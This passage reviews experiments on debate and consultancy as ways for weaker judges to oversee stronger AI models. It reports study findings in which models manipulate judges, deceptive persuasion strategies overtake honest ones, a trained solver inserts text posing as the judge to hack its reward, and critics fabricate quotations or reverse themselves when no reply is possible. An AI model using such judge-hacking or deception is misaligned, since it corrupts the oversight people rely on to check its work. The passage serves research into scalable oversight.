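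Honest participants can also mislead a judge without meaning to. In a report on their earlier debates in February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges tended to endorse plausible arguments when both participants were wrong, and that debate transcripts made this worse. Each judge in the later experiments came from the same model family as its debaters, so the judge and debaters may share blind spots.

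### Debaters with a calculator

Researchers can also give the debaters a tool that the judge lacks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) used 100 school maths problems from GSM8K and let some debaters use a calculator. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the same problems but had no calculator. This hid nothing from the judge, which could in principle do the same sums itself.

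They argue that judge accuracy is a poor way to score such experiments, because a judge who believed whatever a strong model chose to say would be right over 90% of the time on these problems. They instead measure how much better an AI system does by telling the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_T) − log(p_F)

Here p_T is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and p_F is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that one instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logarithms is 0.29. The judge who believes everything gives both answers a probability of 1, so the difference is zero. The measure resembles the earlier comparison of how often right and wrong answers won in the New York data.

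Debate scored highest on average of all the procedures, including the unaided judge. Consultancy scored below the unaided judge, which Sudhir and colleagues attribute to the consultant manipulating the judge during their conversation. The debate result is a point in favour of verification, because debate gave the debaters a stronger reason to be honest even though the judge could see the whole problem.

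The experiment was small, however, with one judge model and easy questions, and the paper calls it demonstrative. Some of the debaters had no calculator, so the average doesn't show how much the calculator contributed. The debaters were also stronger models than the judge, whether or not they had a calculator.

### Expert-level questions

Results are less encouraging on much harder questions. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested models on GPQA and two other sets of expert-level questions, looking at cases where two models gave different answers and one of them was right. In the standard debate, where each model has to defend its answer to the end, the judge was right 49.2% of the time, which is about chance.

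The alternative lets the models change their answers. In each turn, both models identify the premise or step on which their disagreement depends, then either keep their answer or adopt the other's. The discussion ends when they agree, and the judge reads it and gives the final answer. Accuracy rose to 62.1% with this method.

The gain may say little about the judge. Suppose the judge accepts any answer on which the models agree and guesses when they don't. If the models agree on the right answer in a share T of cases and on the wrong one in a share W, the judge's accuracy is

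T + (1 − T − W)/2 = 1/2 + (T − W)/2

A score of 62.1% then requires only that the models converge on the right answer 24 percentage points more often than on the wrong one, so the judge could contribute nothing. Jiang and colleagues' own theory similarly implies that accuracy depends mainly on the two models when they usually reach agreement. They also assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a fundamentally dishonest model would defeat both their method and debate.

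The procedure is therefore a promising way to get answers from honest models, but the 49.2% result is more relevant to hidden-passage research. When the judge was much weaker than the debaters and there was no story to quote, it heard both sides and could barely tell which was right.

### How good the judge has to be

Several of these experiments suggest that debate helps only when the judge is capable enough. Gemma 7B gained nothing from debate even with the text hidden, and the smallest Qwen judge showed no significant gain on code or maths. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) reports a more gradual pattern on TruthfulQA, where the judge's performance rose with its general ability.

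A judge's unaided accuracy isn't a sufficient guide to whether debate will help it, though. Carro and colleagues also tried language models as judges without first assigning them a belief. The debaters had no text that the judges lacked. With debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4% (p = 0.044), while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = 0.068). Neither change is statistically strong, but the two judges started at almost the same accuracy and moved in opposite directions.

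This poses a difficulty for human oversight because a developer can replace a weak judge model with a better one but can't do the same with people. Human judges may be well above the required level in some fields and below it in others. The human results on unfamiliar scientific topics don't show whether people reach that level, because those judges may have lacked facts, skill in weighing arguments, or both.

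A direct test would give human judges the same material as the debaters and enough time to read it, then compare their verdicts with and without a debate. Stories are a bad choice because a careful reader hardly needs the debaters. The material would have to be something people can read in full and still misjudge, such as a program with a subtle fault or a proof with a false step. One debater would have to defend the faulty program or proof as well as it could.

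## Stronger and trained debaters

A method for overseeing superhuman AI has to keep working as AI systems improve. One hidden-passage result suggests that debate might even work better as they improve, because judges choose correctly more often when the debaters are more persuasive. If this held in every setting, developers could train models simply to win debates, which requires no answer key, and expect more accurate verdicts. However, the evidence comes mostly from debates about stories, and the trend may be caused by the story itself.

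### How to measure persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues count a debater as persuasive if judges often pick its answer, whichever answer that is. To get debaters of different strengths, they took four language models and varied how much each one tailored its arguments to a judge. They mainly used best-of-N selection, which keeps only the most convincing of N drafts. With sixteen drafts, the one kept has an 81% chance of being in the most convincing tenth of what the model would write. Some debaters also revised their drafts after reading critiques, but this helped less.

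The team ran a tournament of 20 such debaters, in which each played four matches and argued both sides of every question. It summarised the results as Elo ratings, which chess federations use to rank players. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, then

P(debater 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

A debater rated 200 points above its opponent wins 76% of the time. Khan and colleagues also gave each debater one rating for arguing the correct answer and another for arguing the wrong one. Debaters were generally rated higher when arguing the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. When two copies of the same debater debated 400 new questions, judges were more accurate if that debater had a higher overall rating.

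In a debate between two copies of a model, the judge is right whenever the copy with the correct answer wins, so under the formula, accuracy depends only on the difference between the two ratings. The 76% accuracy of model judges with the strongest debaters corresponds to an advantage of about 200 points for the correct side. Greater persuasiveness improves accuracy only if it helps the correct side more than the wrong one. If training added 300 points to both ratings, the debaters would be far more persuasive, but the judges would be no more accurate.

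The tournament doesn't isolate persuasiveness very well. The underlying model was the best predictor of a debater's rating, with GPT-4-Turbo ahead of the others, and a stronger model presumably also understands the story better. The evidence for the trend also comes from model judges, because the main human test used debaters of only one strength.

### Why persuasive consultants made judges worse

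In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as consultants became more persuasive, because selection helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers, so most of the room for improvement was in deception.

Some of this decline is arithmetic. Suppose a judge agrees with the consultant in a share w of cases, where w is at least half, and the consultant is wrong half the time. Then

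accuracy ≤ 1.5 − w

Michael points out that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Such a judge can't be right more than 60% of the time, and the reported accuracy was 54%. A debate judge can't agree with both debaters, because accepting one answer means rejecting the other. The contrast between the two trends therefore shows that debate protects a gullible judge, which is useful, but it isn't evidence that persuasion favours the truth.

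### What the hidden text adds

Greater persuasive skill tends to favour the truth when debaters argue about a hidden text, because a stronger honest debater finds better quotes, while a stronger liar is still limited to the misleading passages the text contains. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the most common debate error was a weak argument from the honest debater, usually because it chose quotes badly, so the honest side had room to improve.

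Suppose an honest debater finds the decisive passage half the time. The judge is right 95% of the time when the passage is found and 55% when it isn't, or 75% overall. Now suppose both debaters get stronger. The honest one finds the passage 90% of the time, and the liar's greater skill means the judge is right only 40% of the time when the passage isn't found. The judge's overall accuracy still rises to about 90%.

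Without the text, the liar could answer the best honest argument with an equally polished invention, so the judge might be right only 60% of the time even when the honest debater makes its best case. With the same two strong debaters, accuracy would fall to 58%. These numbers are made up, but they show how the same increase in skill can raise accuracy when a text limits the liar and lower it when nothing does. Khan and colleagues could check this by repeating their tournament with arguments only and seeing whether the correct side's advantage still grows.

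### Training debaters on stories

Unlike best-of-N selection, training changes the model and can teach it arguments that it would almost never have written before. In an early attempt, Anthropic (2023) used reinforcement learning to train versions of Claude 2 to debate hidden-passage questions. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing its opponent's, and its reward was how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The debaters' Elo ratings rose, but judges showed no strong tendency to be more accurate with stronger debaters. Anthropic attributes this to the limited ability of the models at the time.

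Training the judge on the answer key raised its accuracy on 500 new questions from 73.1% to 77.7%, while a judge that saw only the questions and answers stayed at 67%. Anthropic also proposes testing whether what a judge learns on some tasks carries over to others. Researchers would train a judge on several tasks, keep it unchanged while debaters train on a new one, and check its verdicts against known answers.

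Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, got a clearer result with a small model, Llama 3 8B. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had trained on human verdicts to make its confidence more reliable. At each turn, the debater writes two alternative speeches for the same side. The debate continues from each, and the judge's average final confidence in that side becomes the speech's reward, r. Training then pushes the model to prefer speech 1 over speech 2 with probability

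P = 1 / (1 + e^(−7(r₁ − r₂)))

If one speech leaves the judge ten points more confident than the other, the target is 67%.

The trained debater won 67% of its debates against other versions of itself, compared with 31% for the version before this training. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points over 433 questions (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants also became more persuasive, but judges did not become more accurate with them.

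Accuracy rose by only four percentage points, although the model became much more persuasive. Its rise from 31% to 67% is a gain of about 260 Elo points. If accuracy rose from, say, 75% to 79%, the correct side's advantage grew by only about 40 Elo points. By this rough calculation, the model gained about 280 points at defending right answers and 240 at defending wrong ones.

The changes in the debaters' speeches fit the explanation based on quotes. The trained debater's speeches contained 96% more quoted words. Trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the quotations in their second speech repeated ones from the first. Arnesen and colleagues also compared debate with two new versions of consultancy to find out why debate works.

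| Procedure | What the judge sees | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One expert's case for an assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two scores averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, written independently | 75% |
| Debate | Both cases, with replies to each other | 77% |

Debate kept seven of its nine extra points when neither expert could see the other's case. Debates with one turn, which leave no room for replies, were as accurate as debates with two. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that refutation did little to change the judge's mind. This matters for questions without a text, because the original argument for debate relies on an opponent who refutes lies. Arnesen and colleagues also warn that stronger models might learn to confuse the judge, for instance with obfuscated arguments, and that access to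 a story may be a poor stand-in for better reasoning.

### Breeding debate strategies

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* describes a method for improving the debaters' instructions without changing the model itself. The researchers started with 35 instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority and deception. In each of 20 generations, they held a tournament, discarded the lower-rated half of nearly every family, and had a language model write variations on the rest.

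In one condition, with a small model and ten questions, an instruction's Elo rating correlated with judge accuracy on new questions (r = 0.892). This correlation is less impressive than it looks because the researchers deliberately selected one of the seven families to be bad at debating. A cluster of very poor debaters can produce a high correlation even if the good ones show no trend.

By contrast, in a run with 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the tournament, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. The researchers advise against selecting for persuasion alone, since it can reward deception. A longer run might have shown whether accuracy fell once deceptive strategies led.

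### Weaker trends without a text

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, from Google DeepMind, calculated Elo ratings on a range of tasks, including some with no information hidden from the judge. Stronger debaters again made judges more accurate, but by less than in earlier work, and best-of-N selection had little effect. Arnesen and colleagues interpret these results less favourably, as a replication on reading comprehension but not on other tasks.

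In these comparisons, debaters get stronger while the judge stays the same, so the gap between them widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimate how much such a gap matters by modeling oversight as a contest between an overseer and a stronger system. When the system is 400 Elo points more capable, oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in their debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in their three other games. Debate succeeds less often against systems stronger than that.

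### Training debaters in mathematics

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used debate to train a model on hard competition problems that came with no text to quote. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model replaces the human raters. Its main weakness is reward hacking, where the model being trained learns to exploit the judge's mistakes and gets higher rewards for worse work.

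A single Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both solver and critic. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as judge. It read each solution and critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic received the rest. The experiment compared this method with training without a critic and with training on the correct answers, which serves as an upper bound.

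| Training | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the ceiling. As Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, the team's statistics treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent, so the two-point gain is less certain than those statistics imply.

The larger benefit of the critic came later in training. Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert remarks posing as the judge or a critic, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. Avoiding the decline matters more than two extra points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked.

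This is the best evidence that debate training can work without a hidden text, but the result took some care to achieve. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome unless the rules restrict the players. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words fixed the problem, but it also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. Telling the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions didn't help, and by late in training it almost never conceded.

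The critic behaved even worse with a weaker judge that couldn't reason privately and had to answer in fewer than fifty words. It routinely made up quotations from the solution, and the judge was easily swayed even though it could see the real solution. The quote check from the hidden-passage experiments would have caught the fabrications, since a solution is also a fixed text. Letting the solver reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge.

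A further experiment suggests that the judge limits what debate can achieve. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the team rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict. The gap between judge and debaters was also small, since the judge could solve 67% of the problems itself and the solver 75%.

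### When judges get worse and answers get better

Another team ran a similar experiment in 2026 on easier problems, with a much weaker judge. The critic learned to harshly condemn every solution. In longer debates, it first called the solution correct, then reversed itself in its final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, but the solver's accuracy kept rising.

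This is possible because the solver only needs to be rewarded more for correct solutions than for wrong ones. A judge that accepts 20% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones is a poor judge, but a correct solution is still twice as likely to be rewarded. Hidden-passage experiments measure how accurate the judge's verdicts are. A developer who uses debate only for training may care more about how accurate the trained model is, and accuracy in one doesn't guarantee accuracy in the other.

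### Selection on code, puzzles and proofs

The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection in 2026 as a cheaper way to predict what training would do. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some runs, 20 replies to each critique. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, scored them. If a solution ranks k-th from the bottom out of N, then the chance that a solver choosing the best of n drafts would pick it is

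(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

The team could therefore calculate the effect of more or less selection on either side without generating anything new. Even so, each problem cost about $500, and the main experiments covered only 28.

Selecting solutions only by the judge's approval raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. On programming problems, the solver won more often but became less accurate. Adding a critic largely prevented this. A further reply from the solver raised accuracy on programs and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where giving the solver more time to think worked better than debate.

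Having a critic improved accuracy, but making the critic more persuasive had no detectable further effect. An ordinary critic did about as well as one that chose its most damaging critique out of ten. Arcadia Alignment cautions that the samples were too noisy to reveal a small benefit, and that a benefit might appear only under stronger selection.

One of the published critiques shows how little a judge may be checking. The problem asks how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M, starting from the centre. The program used the formula NM(NM + N − 1), which gives 6 for two arms of length 1. The critic said the right value was 4, and the judge gave the program no chance of being correct. The true value is 5, so both the program and the critic were wrong. It takes one step to reach the first end, one to return, and three more on average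 to reach the other end. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample. But the judge reached the right verdict through a false calculation, and an equally confident critique might have led it to reject a correct program.

The judge had to answer in one word, so it had no room to do the sum. On the programming problems, though, letting it reason first changed little. Arcadia Alignment also notes that best-of-N selection treats each question separately, so it can't show whether training would teach a model tricks that work on every question.

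### Persuasion with nothing to check against

A flawed program has a failing input and a flawed proof has a wrong step, whether or not the judge notices, and pointing it out is usually the easiest way for a critic to win. A report on whether a city should charge drivers has few errors of that kind. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it much harder to tell sound arguments from merely plausible ones when there is no objective answer.

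The more drafts a solver can choose from, the more likely it is to use a trick that wins over the judge. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a phrase that always persuades the judge, whatever the answer. A solver that picks the best of sixteen drafts will use it 15% of the time, and one that picks the best of 300 will use it 95% of the time. Tricks may also carry over to new problems more easily than skills do. When Kenton and colleagues cut their training data to a fifth, a model learning from correct answers got worse on new problems by more than one learning to please the judge. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

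An opponent's exposure of a trick helps only if it is as convincing as the trick. People may not be reliable judges of this either. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, each person heard both sides of a detective case, but rewriting one side to exploit biases still shifted verdicts by almost nine percentage points. Developers also can't simply rely on rules with a mathematical guarantee, because researchers who trained language models on prover-estimator debate reported in 2026 that the theory's assumptions systematically failed to hold in practice.

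Word limits helped in mathematics, where a critic can often name an error in one sentence. A 150-word limit would be more restrictive for someone explaining why a report gives too little weight to night-shift workers. Retraining the judge would also help, but that requires reliable verdicts to train on, which the developer lacks for open-ended work.

Comparing two judges' decisions can show, without an answer key, that a model may have learned to exploit one of them. Arnesen and colleagues had a second model, which had played no part in training, judge their debates. The debaters' win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, which suggests that the consultants had learned to exploit one judge. A developer could run the same check on debates about policy reports, but it would miss any weakness that both judges share, including those learned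 from people.

The correct side's advantage is still the most informative measure, but calculating it requires knowing which side is correct. Developers could estimate it by planting errors in some reports and measuring, after each round of training, how much more often the critic wins against the flawed reports than against the sound ones. If that difference shrinks while debaters keep getting better at persuading the judge, their persuasiveness has begun to grow faster than the judge's accuracy.
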